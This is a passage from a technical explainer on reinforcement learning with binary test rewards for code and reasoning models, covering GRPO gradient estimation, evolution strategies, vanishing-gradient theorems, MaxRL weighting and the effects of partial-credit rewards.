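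He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, twice on the same 5,000 or so problems with GRPO and binary rewards, changing only the tests. They evaluated the best version from the first 100 steps of each run on 105 separate problems. Before training, 38.5 percent of the model's samples were correct. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0 percent, and training with HardTests raised it to 39.4 percent. Those differences amount to one or two problems and could be noise. The gap was larger when the model had ten attempts at each problem. It solved 59 of the 105 before training, about 60 after training with TACO's tests, and 68 after training with HardTests.

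## The reward as a function of the model's parameters

Training changes a model's parameters, but the text of a program changes only if the new parameters lead the model to write different tokens. How the reward responds to a small change in the parameters therefore depends on how the software chooses tokens. With greedy decoding, each setting of the parameters produces one program for a given problem, so the binary reward is either 0 or 1. With sampling, each setting gives every program some probability, so the expected reward can take any value between 0 and 1. These two functions have very different gradients, even though they come from the same network and the same tests.

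### Greedy decoding gives a staircase

Suppose a model has written the median function correctly up to `s[n//2` in the odd branch. The index is right if the next token closes the bracket, but one too low if the model continues with `- 1`. Let t be the model's score for the right token minus its score for the wrong one, and suppose the rest of the program will be correct either way.

Greedy decoding picks the right token whenever t is positive, so the binary reward is 1 for every positive t and 0 for every negative t. Raising t from −5 to −1 brings the model much closer to writing a correct program, but the reward stays at 0. The derivative of the reward is 0 everywhere except at t = 0, where the reward jumps and has no derivative.

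The same is true of a whole program and billions of parameters. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) prove it in *CORD* for a related system, a language model that can fill in the positions of a text in any order, with 24 adjustable numbers that control the order. At each step, the software fills the position with the highest score. If that score is strictly higher than the second-highest, a small enough change in the 24 numbers doesn't alter the choice. The next step then starts from the same partial text, so the same argument applies. Because a text has a finite number of steps, some range of changes is small enough for all of them, and within that range the text and its reward stay the same. The proof mainly requires scores that change continuously, so it also applies to a network's parameters and the greedy choice of tokens.

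The flat regions can be very narrow. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) moved all the parameters of Qwen2.5-7B along one random direction and measured its accuracy on 800 Sudoku puzzles under greedy decoding. The results for different puzzles change at different points along the way, so the average accuracy forms a staircase with many tiny steps. The curve was jagged, and much of its variation occurred over distances far shorter than the parameter changes they used in training. Its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, even though the curve rises and falls repeatedly.

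### Sampling gives a smooth average

Let P(y) be the probability that the policy writes program y. It is the product of the probabilities of the program's tokens. Each of those comes from a softmax, so P(y) changes smoothly with the parameters θ. The expected reward for one problem is

J(θ) = Σ P(y) R(y),

where the sum runs over all programs the model might write. The parameters affect P(y) but not R(y), because a given program passes or fails the tests no matter which model wrote it. With a binary reward, the sum is the total probability of all full-pass programs, which is the success probability p.

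Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters. Differentiating the sum gives

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇P(y).

The reward is a constant in each term, so nothing here requires a derivative of the test results. But the sum covers far more programs than any computer could list. To estimate it from samples, it has to become an average over the policy, with P(y) as the weight. The derivative of a logarithm makes this possible. As *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) sets out, ∇log P(y) = ∇P(y) / P(y), and therefore ∇P(y) = P(y) ∇log P(y). Substituting this gives

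∇J = Σ P(y) R(y) ∇log P(y),

which is the average of R(y) ∇log P(y) over programs drawn from the policy. With N samples y₁ to y_N, the estimate is

∇J ≈ (1/N) Σ R(yᵢ) ∇log P(yᵢ).

P(yᵢ) is the product of the sample's token probabilities, so ∇log P(yᵢ) is the sum of the gradients of the tokens' log-probabilities. KC and Morrison give the formula for code in this form. The trainer runs each program, multiplies its token gradients by its reward, and averages over the samples.

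Subtracting a baseline b from every reward doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all programs add to 1, so their gradients add to 0, and the extra term b Σ ∇P(y) is zero. This requires that the baseline not depend on the sample it applies to. Li and colleagues also trained models with RLOO, which meets this condition by using the mean reward of the other samples in the group. GRPO's group mean includes the sample itself, which shrinks the average update to 15/16 of its size in a group of 16. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect.

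### One uncertain token

In the median example, the softmax over two tokens turns the score difference t into

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Because the rest of the program is correct, the probability p of the right index is also the success probability and the expected binary reward. Its slope with respect to t is p(1 − p), and the sampling formula gives the same result. A sample with the right index has a reward of 1 and contributes the derivative of log p with respect to t, which is 1 − p. A sample with the wrong index has a reward of 0 and contributes nothing. A share p of all samples have the right index, so the average contribution is p(1 − p).

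| Score difference t | Greedy reward | Success probability p | Slope of p | Groups of 16 with no pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 90% |
| −2 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 13% |
| 0 | jumps | 0.5 | 0.25 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.105 | under 0.01% |

At t = −5, the greedy reward has a slope of exactly 0, while the expected reward has a small positive slope that points towards the right index. Because this slope is small, progress is slow at first. If t rose at a rate equal to the slope, it would take about 147 units of time to get from −5 to −2 and about 11 more to reach 0.

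These figures use the exact slope, but the trainer has to estimate it from a group of samples. If k of the 16 programs pass, the estimate, with the group mean as the baseline, is k(16 − k)/256. That is 0 for no passes and about 0.06 for one. At t = −5, nine groups in ten therefore leave t unchanged, and most of the others move it roughly nine times as far as the true slope would.

GRPO makes the jumps bigger by dividing the estimate by the standard deviation, which turns it into √(k(16 − k))/16, or about 0.24 for a single pass. In a very large group, the slope would become √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.082 at t = −5 instead of 0.0066. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that this is the slope of 2 arcsin(√p), so GRPO with binary rewards in effect maximizes that quantity. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives a similar result for groups of finite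 size: GRPO maximizes some function of p that rises whenever p does. For a single problem, the division therefore changes the speed of learning but not its goal. An update of 0 also stays 0 after the division. Because so many groups of 16 contain no pass at t = −5, the average GRPO update there is about 0.025, less than a third of the figure for a very large group.

The pass-rate reward doesn't help here. The pass rate is 0.4 with the wrong odd-branch index and 1 with the right one, so

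pass-rate reward = 0.4 + 0.6 × binary reward.

The slope of the expected pass rate is 0.6p(1 − p), which is smaller than the binary slope but has the same sign everywhere. GRPO removes this difference in size because it standardizes the rewards, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that standardizing cancels any shift or positive rescaling. The two rewards therefore give identical updates, and at t = −5 the same 90 percent of groups produce no update under either reward.

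### The slope that the estimate doesn't use

A pass-fail reward lacks local gradient information in three ways. The reward has no derivative with respect to the program's text because the text is discrete. Under greedy decoding, the reward's derivative with respect to the model's parameters is 0 almost everywhere. When the trainer estimates the gradient of the expected reward from sampled programs, the estimate contains no information about how the reward would change if one of those programs were slightly different.

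The expected reward does have a gradient. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly 0, so p is above 0 as long as some program of the permitted length passes. The term ∇log P(y) gives the effect of every parameter on the probability of a sampled program, but this information is about the network, and the tests contribute only one number per program.

Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) note in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that the score-function estimator works even if the reward is discontinuous, but "ignores all local geometry" of the reward. They contrast it with the pathwise estimator, which differentiates through the reward and is usually less noisy. The pathwise estimator needs a reward with a usable slope, which a test result doesn't have.

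Replacing the jump with a steep but smooth curve wouldn't solve the problem. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the function 1/(1 + exp(−x/T)), which approaches a jump as T shrinks. The function has a derivative everywhere, but it is almost flat outside a narrow band around x = 0. Suppose T is 0.001 and x comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only about 0.4 percent of samples fall within 0.005 of zero, where nearly all of the rise takes place, so sixteen samples would all miss it about 94 percent of the time. The pathwise estimate would then be close to 0, and it would look reliable because the samples would agree with one another.

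Asadulaev and colleagues argue that methods such as GRPO nevertheless pass more useful information back through the network than one would expect from a single number. In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, later tokens depend on the internal states at earlier positions, so the gradient of a later token's log-probability also adjusts the computations at those positions. Their exact result assumes that the whole process, including the reward, is differentiable. For real tokens, they get an approximation with a gap at each sampling step. Their argument may help explain why training works so well once some samples score better than others. Backpropagation still can't separate two failed programs with the same reward, because their advantages are equal before it begins.

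### Two uncertain tokens

Partial credit does better when the model is unsure of both indices. Suppose the model chooses the two indices independently, getting the odd-branch index right with probability q and the even-branch index right with probability r. The expected pass rate is then 0.6q + 0.4r, while the expected binary reward is qr because both indices must be right.

| | Binary reward | Pass-rate reward |
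|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | qr | 0.6q + 0.4r |
| Slope for the odd-branch index | q(1 − q)r | 0.6q(1 − q) |
| Slope for the even-branch index | r(1 − r)q | 0.4r(1 − r) |
| Slope for the odd-branch index at q = r = 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Slope for the even-branch index at q = r = 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Groups of 16 with no update at q = r = 0.1 | 85% | 3% |

The binary slope for each index is proportional to the probability that the other index is right, because correcting one earns no reward unless the other is already right. The pass-rate slope doesn't have this factor. For the odd-branch index, it is 0.6/r times the binary slope, which is six times at r = 0.1 and sixty times at r = 0.01. The binary slope is larger when r is above 0.6.

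GRPO narrows the gap by dividing by the standard deviation, which enlarges binary rewards more because they vary less when successes are rare. In very large groups, the slopes for the odd-branch index at q = r = 0.1 become about 0.09 and 0.25, a ratio of less than three. In groups of 16, the binary reward has a further disadvantage because most of its groups produce no update.

The same product appears in *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer one question about several versions of a large photograph that differ only in a small object. A set counts as solved if the model answers every version correctly, so the probability of solving it is the product of the separate success probabilities. Lin and colleagues point out that if the model never answers one version correctly, the other versions contribute nothing to the product's gradient, so they maximize the sum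 of the probabilities plus a multiple of their product. A model trained this way solved 63.3 percent of the test sets, compared with 58.7 percent for one trained on the sum alone. Rewarding complete success therefore still helped once the model could also learn from partial success. However, *ViRA* scores each version separately, whereas both indices in the median function share one program and one reward.

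Partial credit works best when only the two indices are uncertain. When the sort is a third uncertain choice, the slope under partial credit can have the opposite sign from the binary slope. Let u be the probability that the model includes the call to `sorted`. The program passes 1 + r tests on average without the sort and 6q + 4r with it, so including it changes the average by 6q + 3r − 1. At q = r = 0.1, this change is −0.1. The slope of the expected pass rate with respect to the score for including the sort is then −0.01u(1 − u), while the binary slope is +0.01u(1 − u).

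The two rewards' slopes for the sort are thus equal in size but opposite in sign, and the binary reward has the right sign. The pass-rate reward would probably recover in this example, because it still raises both q and r, and its slope for the sort also becomes positive once they exceed about 0.11. But a larger signal isn't always better, even when the gradient is exact and free of sampling noise.

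### The same advantage for every token

So far, the only uncertain tokens have been ones that affect the test results. Real programs also contain many choices that don't, such as variable names, comments and the order of independent statements. When a program passes, GRPO gives a variable name as much credit as the correct index.

The credit for irrelevant choices cancels out only on average. Suppose the odd-branch index is right half the time and the program contains 100 other choices, each between two equally likely options that don't affect the tests. With a baseline of 0.5, a passing sample has an advantage of +0.5 and a failing one −0.5. For each choice, a sample contributes the advantage times +0.5 to an option's score if the model picked that option, and the advantage times −0.5 if it picked the other.

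For the index, these signs always match because the right index has a positive advantage and the wrong one has a negative advantage. Every sample therefore contributes +0.25. For a variable name, the signs match only half the time, so each sample contributes +0.25 or −0.25 at random. Averaged over 16 samples, the contribution is still 0.25 for the index, but for each irrelevant choice it is about 0.06 in a random direction.

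The push on each irrelevant choice is only a quarter the size of the push on the index, but there are 100 such choices. Together, these random pushes have a length of about 0.63, two and a half times that of the useful part of the update. The two parts would be equal with 100 samples, and reducing the random part to a tenth of the useful part would take 10,000. The random part is relatively larger when successes are rare. When only one program in a GRPO group of 16 passes, the typical push on an irrelevant choice is about half the size of the push on the index, because the update mostly reinforces whatever that one program happened to contain.

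Training can tolerate much of this noise. A random push towards one variable name does no harm by itself, and the next group may well reverse it, whereas the pushes on the index add up. But the noise grows with the length of the text. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) shows that the variance of a simple policy-gradient estimate rises almost linearly with the number of choices in a sample when each choice has only a weak connection to the reward. A response with thousands of tokens of reasoning before the program is therefore a hard case.

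### Adding noise to the parameters

Salimans and colleagues used evolution strategies, a method that doesn't assign credit to tokens. It adds random noise to the parameters instead of drawing tokens at random. The trainer makes several copies of the model, adds different noise to each, and scores the programs that each copy writes. It then moves the original parameters in the direction of the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly. The trainer doesn't need to differentiate through the network.

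Let F(θ) be the reward under greedy decoding, and let ε be a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each parameter. The number σ sets the size of the noise. Evolution strategies maximize the average of F(θ + σε) over ε, which is the average height of the staircase in a region around θ. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with a Directional-Gaussian-Smoothing Evolution Strategy* (2020) notes that this average is always differentiable, even where F is not. Its gradient is

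(1/σ) × the average of F(θ + σε) ε,

which follows from the same log-derivative identity as the policy gradient, applied to the distribution of the noise.

Both methods therefore smooth the same step function. In the one-token example, sampling from the softmax is equivalent to adding noise from the bell-shaped logistic distribution to t and then choosing greedily. With evolution strategies, the trainer can choose the width of the noise. If the noise added to t is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the slope at t = −5 is only about 0.0000015, because the noise almost never carries t past 0. With a standard deviation of 5, the slope is 0.048, about seven times the slope under sampling. With 50, it falls back to 0.008, because the noise is so wide that the value of t hardly matters. Zhou and colleagues prove the general result for small noise in their system: as the noise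 shrinks to zero, the chance that all samples in a group get the same reward approaches 1, and the learning signal vanishes.

Adding noise to the parameters has an advantage for long texts, because the variance from the noise doesn't grow with the number of tokens. The drawback is that a network has millions or billions of parameters, and a handful of random directions seems far too few to find a good one. Salimans and colleagues trained much smaller networks to play Atari games, and Qiu, Gan and colleagues report in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) that earlier work of this kind used 10,000 or more perturbed copies per step.

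Qiu and colleagues nevertheless applied the method to all the parameters of language models, with only 30 copies per step and greedy decoding. Their task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a given value. They compared the results with GRPO and with PPO, the older policy-gradient method on which GRPO builds. These are the percentages of problems solved by the Qwen2.5 models:

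| Parameters | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |

The result for the smallest model is the most striking, because that model almost never solved a problem before training and the policy-gradient methods barely improved it. But other researchers have not found such a large lead for evolution strategies. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, with the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and another of similar size. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from the GRPO settings, although Qiu and colleagues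 tuned those separately for each model.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO and evolution strategies on mathematics problems, using equal amounts of computation. GRPO raised the average accuracy of a single answer more, but evolution strategies did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. After training on easy problems, GRPO left models worse than before on both measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. Ba and colleagues also dispute the claim about forgetting and attribute the earlier finding to overfitting on a small training set. All these models were trained on arithmetic and mathematics, so the results may not carry over to programs and test suites.

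Uniform failure is also a problem for evolution strategies. The score of each copy of the model is usually an average over many problems, so the copies rarely tie. But a problem that no copy solves adds zero to every score, so it doesn't affect the update.

Dailey and colleagues investigated how 30 copies can be enough. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 800 Sudoku or Countdown problems and compared each copy with the model it came from. Salimans and colleagues had considered it crucial that some copies do better than the original. Many copies did early in training, but later all 30 were worse at nearly every step, and the original model still kept improving.

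Their explanation is that random noise damages a trained model, and in a space with billions of dimensions, random changes have almost the same length and do about the same damage. Subtracting the mean score removes this shared loss, as a baseline does, and leaves the differences between directions. To check this, they tested the same 300 directions at several sizes. Directions that did relatively well at a large size also tended to do relatively well at a small one.

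The resulting update is still mostly noise. Dailey and colleagues estimate that for every unit the parameters move in the direction that improves the reward, they move about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. This extra movement seems to do the model little harm. Ba and colleagues likewise found that a small share of the parameter changes produced the improvement, and that most of the others contributed little.

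Dailey and colleagues also tried noise at a tenth and a quarter of the usual size. More of the copies then did better than the original, but training made much less progress. At that scale, the small jumps in the reward obscured the differences between good and bad directions.

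## Theorems on rare success and on partial credit

The slopes in the median example come from a model with only one or two uncertain tokens. Several theorems cover more general models. Some describe what happens when nearly all samples get the same reward, and one describes how partial credit can delay learning a correct answer.

### When nearly every sample gets the same reward

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved an upper bound on the gradient of the expected reward for a single prompt. It holds for any reward between −1 and 1 and any model that chooses tokens through a softmax:

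‖∇J‖ ≤ 6Lγσ^(2/3)

The left side is the norm of the gradient. On the right, L is the number of tokens in the output, γ is the largest change in the token scores per unit of a small parameter change, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's possible outputs. If σ is close to 0, the gradient is too, even when the expected reward is far from its maximum.

The proof splits the outputs by whether their reward is more than a distance c from the average. Chebyshev's inequality limits the total probability of the distant outputs to σ²/c², so they contribute at most 4Lγσ²/c² to the gradient. The remaining outputs have similar rewards. Since softmax probabilities add up to 1, training can only move probability between outputs, and moving it among outputs with similar rewards barely changes the average reward. These outputs contribute at most 2Lγc. Setting c = σ^(2/3) turns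 the two limits into 4Lγσ^(2/3) and 2Lγσ^(2/3), which add up to the bound, 6Lγσ^(2/3).

With a binary reward, σ is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0 and at p = 1, so the gradient vanishes at both ends. Near either end, moving probability between the programs the model is likely to write barely changes the average reward, because nearly all of them pass or nearly all fail.

More samples can't fix this, because the bound applies to the exact gradient. Razin and colleagues tested this on classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several random labels for every example. They then chose one correct label per example, with a reward of 1 for that label and −1 for any other. For some examples, the correct label was one to which the model now gave little probability. On handwritten digits, small photographs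 and pairs of sentences, reinforcement learning with exact gradients failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly.

Razin and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier trained in very small steps, the time reinforcement learning needs to make the correct label the most probable one grows at least in proportion to 1/σ², while supervised training needs at most a multiple of log(1/σ). Similarly, in the median example, raising the score difference t from −5 to 0 takes about 158 units of time when t follows the slope of p, but about 6 under supervised training, where t follows the slope of log p, which is 1 − p. Starting from t = −10, the times are about 22,000 and 11.

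Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales gradients for a whole batch of problems at once, so a problem with a tiny gradient still contributes very little compared with the others. Raising the learning rate has the same limitation. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.10, and learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave at most 0.05. Adding a supervised phase beforehand raised the reward to 0.54, though some of that gain presumably came directly from the supervised training.

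The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee a useful gradient when σ is large. It also doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation separately for each problem. For binary rewards, an exact formula covers both cases.

### The gradient gap

Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, compare the average of ∇log P(y) over the programs that pass, g₊, with its average over the programs that fail, g₋. They call the difference the gradient gap, and it satisfies

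∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋).

The formula follows from two facts. Only passing programs receive a reward, so ∇p = p g₊. The average of ∇log P(y) over all programs is 0, so p g₊ + (1 − p) g₋ = 0. The second equation gives g₊ − g₋ = g₊/(1 − p), and multiplying by p(1 − p) gives p g₊, which equals ∇p.

In the one-token example, the gap is 1 for every value of t, so the small slope at t = −5 comes entirely from the factor p(1 − p). The formula also improves on the general bound. Each token adds at most 2γ to the length of ∇log P(y), so the gap can't exceed 4Lγ, and the gradient can't exceed 4Lγp(1 − p). At p = 0.01, this limit is about 0.04Lγ, compared with 1.3Lγ from the general bound. Apart from any adjustment for length, the average GRPO update in a very large group is √(p(1 − p)) times the gap, so it also vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1, but more slowly than the gradient.

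Dividing ∇p by p(1 − p) gives the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so the gap shows how to raise the log-odds fastest. Suk and Duan use this to follow a whole training run. For each step, they multiply the step size by the component of the gap in the direction of the update. They then add up the positive results to get a total M. If every step is small enough, the success probability after training is at least

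p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) e^(−M/2)),

where p₀ is the starting value, which must be above 0. If M grows without limit, p approaches 1. If M stays bounded and the step sizes shrink fast enough, p stays below 1. The proof assumes that ∇log P(y) is bounded and changes gradually with the parameters.

By this formula, a total of M ≈ 9.2 is enough to raise the success probability from p₀ = 0.01 to at least 0.5, and M ≈ 27.6 is enough when p₀ is one in a million. A starting probability 10,000 times lower therefore requires only three times as much progress in the right direction. Finding that direction is difficult because estimating g₊ requires passing samples, and a group with none adds nothing to M.

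Updates in the correct direction can still fail if the steps are too large. Suk and Duan construct a case in which every update has a positive component along the gap, but too large a constant step drives p to 0. Failing outputs are often much more varied than passing ones, so a large step can make a few failing outputs far more likely, which outweighs the average improvement.

Suk and Duan also find that the safe step size shrinks as responses get longer, and shrinks in proportion to 1 − p as the success rate p approaches 1. GRPO's effective step shrinks only in proportion to √(1 − p), so it eventually becomes too large. They suggest that this may be why training often stalls below a success rate of 100 percent, but they haven't shown that it is the cause.

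They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of math problems, and accuracy rose with M roughly as the theory predicts. However, they used the same formula to estimate the gap from the GRPO updates, so this tests the theory only weakly.

### Giving rare successes more weight

The factor p(1 − p) suggests a remedy, which is to multiply the gradient by something that is large when p is small. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show that several training objectives already have this form. Each one has a gradient of w(p)∇p for a single problem, and they differ only in the weight w(p):

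| Objective | Weight w(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Log-likelihood | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| MaxRL, 16 samples | (1 − (1 − p)¹⁶)/p | 14.9 | 2 | 1.01 |

The log-likelihood objective, log p, is the counterpart of supervised training, except that any passing program counts as correct. Its gradient is (1 − p) times the gap, which doesn't vanish as p approaches 0. In the one-token example, with exact gradients, t takes about 158 units of time to rise from −5 to 0 under the expected reward, 24 under GRPO and 6 under log-likelihood.

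A higher learning rate would speed up all three, but it wouldn't change the relative weight each gives to different problems. Log-likelihood gives a problem with p = 0.01 about 99 times the weight of one with p = 0.99. GRPO gives the two problems equal weight, even though the model already solves the second almost every time.

The exact gradient of log p is g₊, the average of ∇log P(y) over passing programs. When K of N samples pass, the usual estimate sums ∇log P(y) over the passing samples and divides by N. To estimate g₊, Tajwar and colleagues divide by K instead, and call the method MaxRL.

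With a finite number of samples, MaxRL only approximately maximizes log p. At least one of N samples passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. If any pass, the average over the passing samples is g₊ = ∇p/p in expectation; if none pass, the estimate is 0. The expected estimate is therefore ∇p/p times the probability of at least one pass, which gives the weight in the last row of the table.

Tajwar and colleagues arrive at the same weight from the series

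log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The k-th term contains the probability that k samples all fail. Using N samples amounts to keeping the first N terms. With one sample, the result is the gradient of the expected reward, and more samples bring it closer to the gradient of log p. Extra samples therefore change what MaxRL maximizes, while in ordinary policy-gradient training they only reduce noise.

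In practice, Tajwar and colleagues also subtract a baseline, so a sample's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, all divided by that mean. If one program in a group of 16 passes, the passing program's advantage is 15, compared with 3.87 under GRPO. If eight pass, the two methods give the same advantages.

If no sample passes, neither method produces an update. At p = 0.01, this happens in 85 percent of groups of 16. MaxRL's weight also can't exceed the number of samples. At p = 0.0001, the log-likelihood weight is 10,000, but MaxRL's weight with 16 samples is about 16. For a fixed group size, MaxRL's average update therefore still vanishes as p approaches 0.

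Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, because exact log-likelihood training is possible on that task. Training on the expected reward made hardly any progress from its low starting point, even with many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched exact log-likelihood training.

In the next experiment, a small model trained on a million different mazes, after a short supervised phase to make sure it sometimes succeeded. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

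MaxRL's advantage took longer to appear on GSM8K, a fixed set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 passes and continued to improve.

The largest experiment trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO on four separate sets of problems. Assuming a perfect checker, it also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to find a correct answer as often as GRPO. Tajwar and colleagues mention programming as a natural application because tests can check the answers, but these experiments covered only images, mazes and mathematics.

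### Many policies get a perfect score

Changing the weight does not change which policies are optimal. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a binary reward usually has infinitely many optimal policies. A policy that always writes the same correct median function has an expected reward of 1, and so does one that divides its probability among a hundred correct versions. The same is true of log p, and of the pass-rate reward, which also gives every full-pass program a reward of 1.

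A penalty for drifting from the starting model can break the tie. The penalty is usually a multiple β of the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Dymetman proves that as β approaches 0, the best policy approaches the starting model restricted to its correct outputs. If the starting model writes one correct program with probability 0.06, another with 0.03 and no other correct ones, the limiting policy writes them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

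This assumes that the network can represent the ideal policy, which it may not be able to do. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that count as correct if the first and last digits match. The policy has to choose the last digit based only on the middle one. Nine sequences are correct, but with a weak penalty, training with exact gradients put 99.6 percent of the probability on 0, 0, 0. Other policies with the same restriction stay much closer to the ideal, although they make more errors.

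Dymetman argues that large language models face similar pressure, because repeating one correct answer is easier than keeping many in the right proportions. The argument isn't a proof for such models, but it fits the observation that training often raises the accuracy of single answers while reducing the chance that at least one of many is correct. MaxRL lost much less variety than GRPO in experiments on mathematics problems, so the path training takes also matters, even when many possible final models have the same score.

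### A middling answer can delay the best one

Partial credit can make rewards vary even when no program passes every test, which avoids a vanishing gradient at the start of training. But it can also lead to a vanishing gradient later. Shang, Strauss and colleagues prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that an output with a middling reward can attract probability and delay the best output for an arbitrarily long time.

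Their theorem concerns a single prompt with a finite list of outputs. One output has the highest reward, one has a middling reward, and all the others share the same low reward. Each output has its own score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, so each output's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage.

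For example, suppose a correct program has a reward of 1 and a probability of 5 in a million, a partly correct program has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 95 percent, and all other programs have a reward of 0. The average reward is about 0.57, so the correct program has an advantage of 0.43 and the partly correct one only 0.03. But the partly correct program is so much more common that its score rises about 13,000 times as fast, so the correct program becomes rarer although its score is rising too.

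As the partly correct program comes to make up nearly all samples, the average reward approaches 0.6 and that program's advantage approaches 0. The rewards then hardly vary, so the gradient is close to 0. Training can still reach the correct program, because that program keeps a positive advantage, but progress is very slow.

Shang and colleagues compare this with giving the middling output the lowest reward, as a binary reward would. If p₀ is the initial probability of the best output, training with the middling reward takes time of order at least p₀^(−14/13), while training with the lowest reward takes time of order at most 1/p₀. The difference between these times grows without limit as p₀ approaches 0.

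The proven ratio between them grows slowly, however. Ignoring constants, it is p₀^(−1/13), or about 3 when p₀ is one in a million. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so the true delay could be longer. The conditions are also demanding. With rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, the middling output must start with at least about 94 percent of the probability and the best one with less than about 8 in a million. Fewer than one in 7,500 groups of 16 samples would then contain the best output, so a trainer using samples and binary rewards would almost never get an update either. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues found similar trends in small simulations with sampled gradients.

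Adding the middling reward increases the initial reward variance, even though it slows training. The variance collapses only later, as probability concentrates on the middling output. A large spread of rewards in the first groups therefore does not guarantee that partial credit will continue to help.

### Related programs and competing constraints

The assumption that each output has its own separate score is unrealistic for programs. A median function with one wrong index shares almost all its tokens with the correct version, so making one more likely often makes the other more likely too. Shang and colleagues also analyse related outputs. If raising the score of the middling output lowers that of the best one, the delay gets worse, and training may never reach the best output. If raising one score also raises the other, the middling output need not hinder training. When the two outputs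 are extremely similar, a reward for the middling one may even be necessary to reach the best one.

The example with two uncertain indices has no trap because the two choices are independent. Partial credit for a program with one correct index reinforces a choice that the fully correct program also contains.

Shang and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on instruction following, not code. They took ordinary prompts and added two constraints on the response, such as starting with a verb, using the same two for every prompt in a dataset. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise.

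When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could lead it to learn both. When the two constraints were about equally difficult at the start, both rewards tended to work well.

The first result is hard to explain if the choices are independent. Once the model always satisfies the easier constraint, the partial reward is 0.5 plus half the binary reward, and GRPO gives identical updates for both. The damage must therefore have happened earlier. Perhaps many responses that satisfied the easier constraint were less likely to satisfy the harder one, and partial credit reinforced them. Programs could have the same problem if a shortcut that passes many tests is incompatible with a correct algorithm.

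Shang and colleagues also report counterexamples. In some cases, the model satisfied one constraint far more often than the other at the start, but partial credit still taught it both quickly, even where the binary reward failed. They cite another group's experiment in which the model almost never gave a fully correct answer at first, and training worked better when it began with partial credit and later switched to a binary reward. A difference in initial difficulty therefore suggests that partial credit may work poorly, but it doesn't determine which reward will work better.

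### Extending the weights to partial credit

MaxRL requires a binary reward. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends it to rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. The extended method, TailRL, treats every threshold in that range as a separate pass-fail test and maximizes the log-probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. TailRL is identical to MaxRL when the reward is binary.

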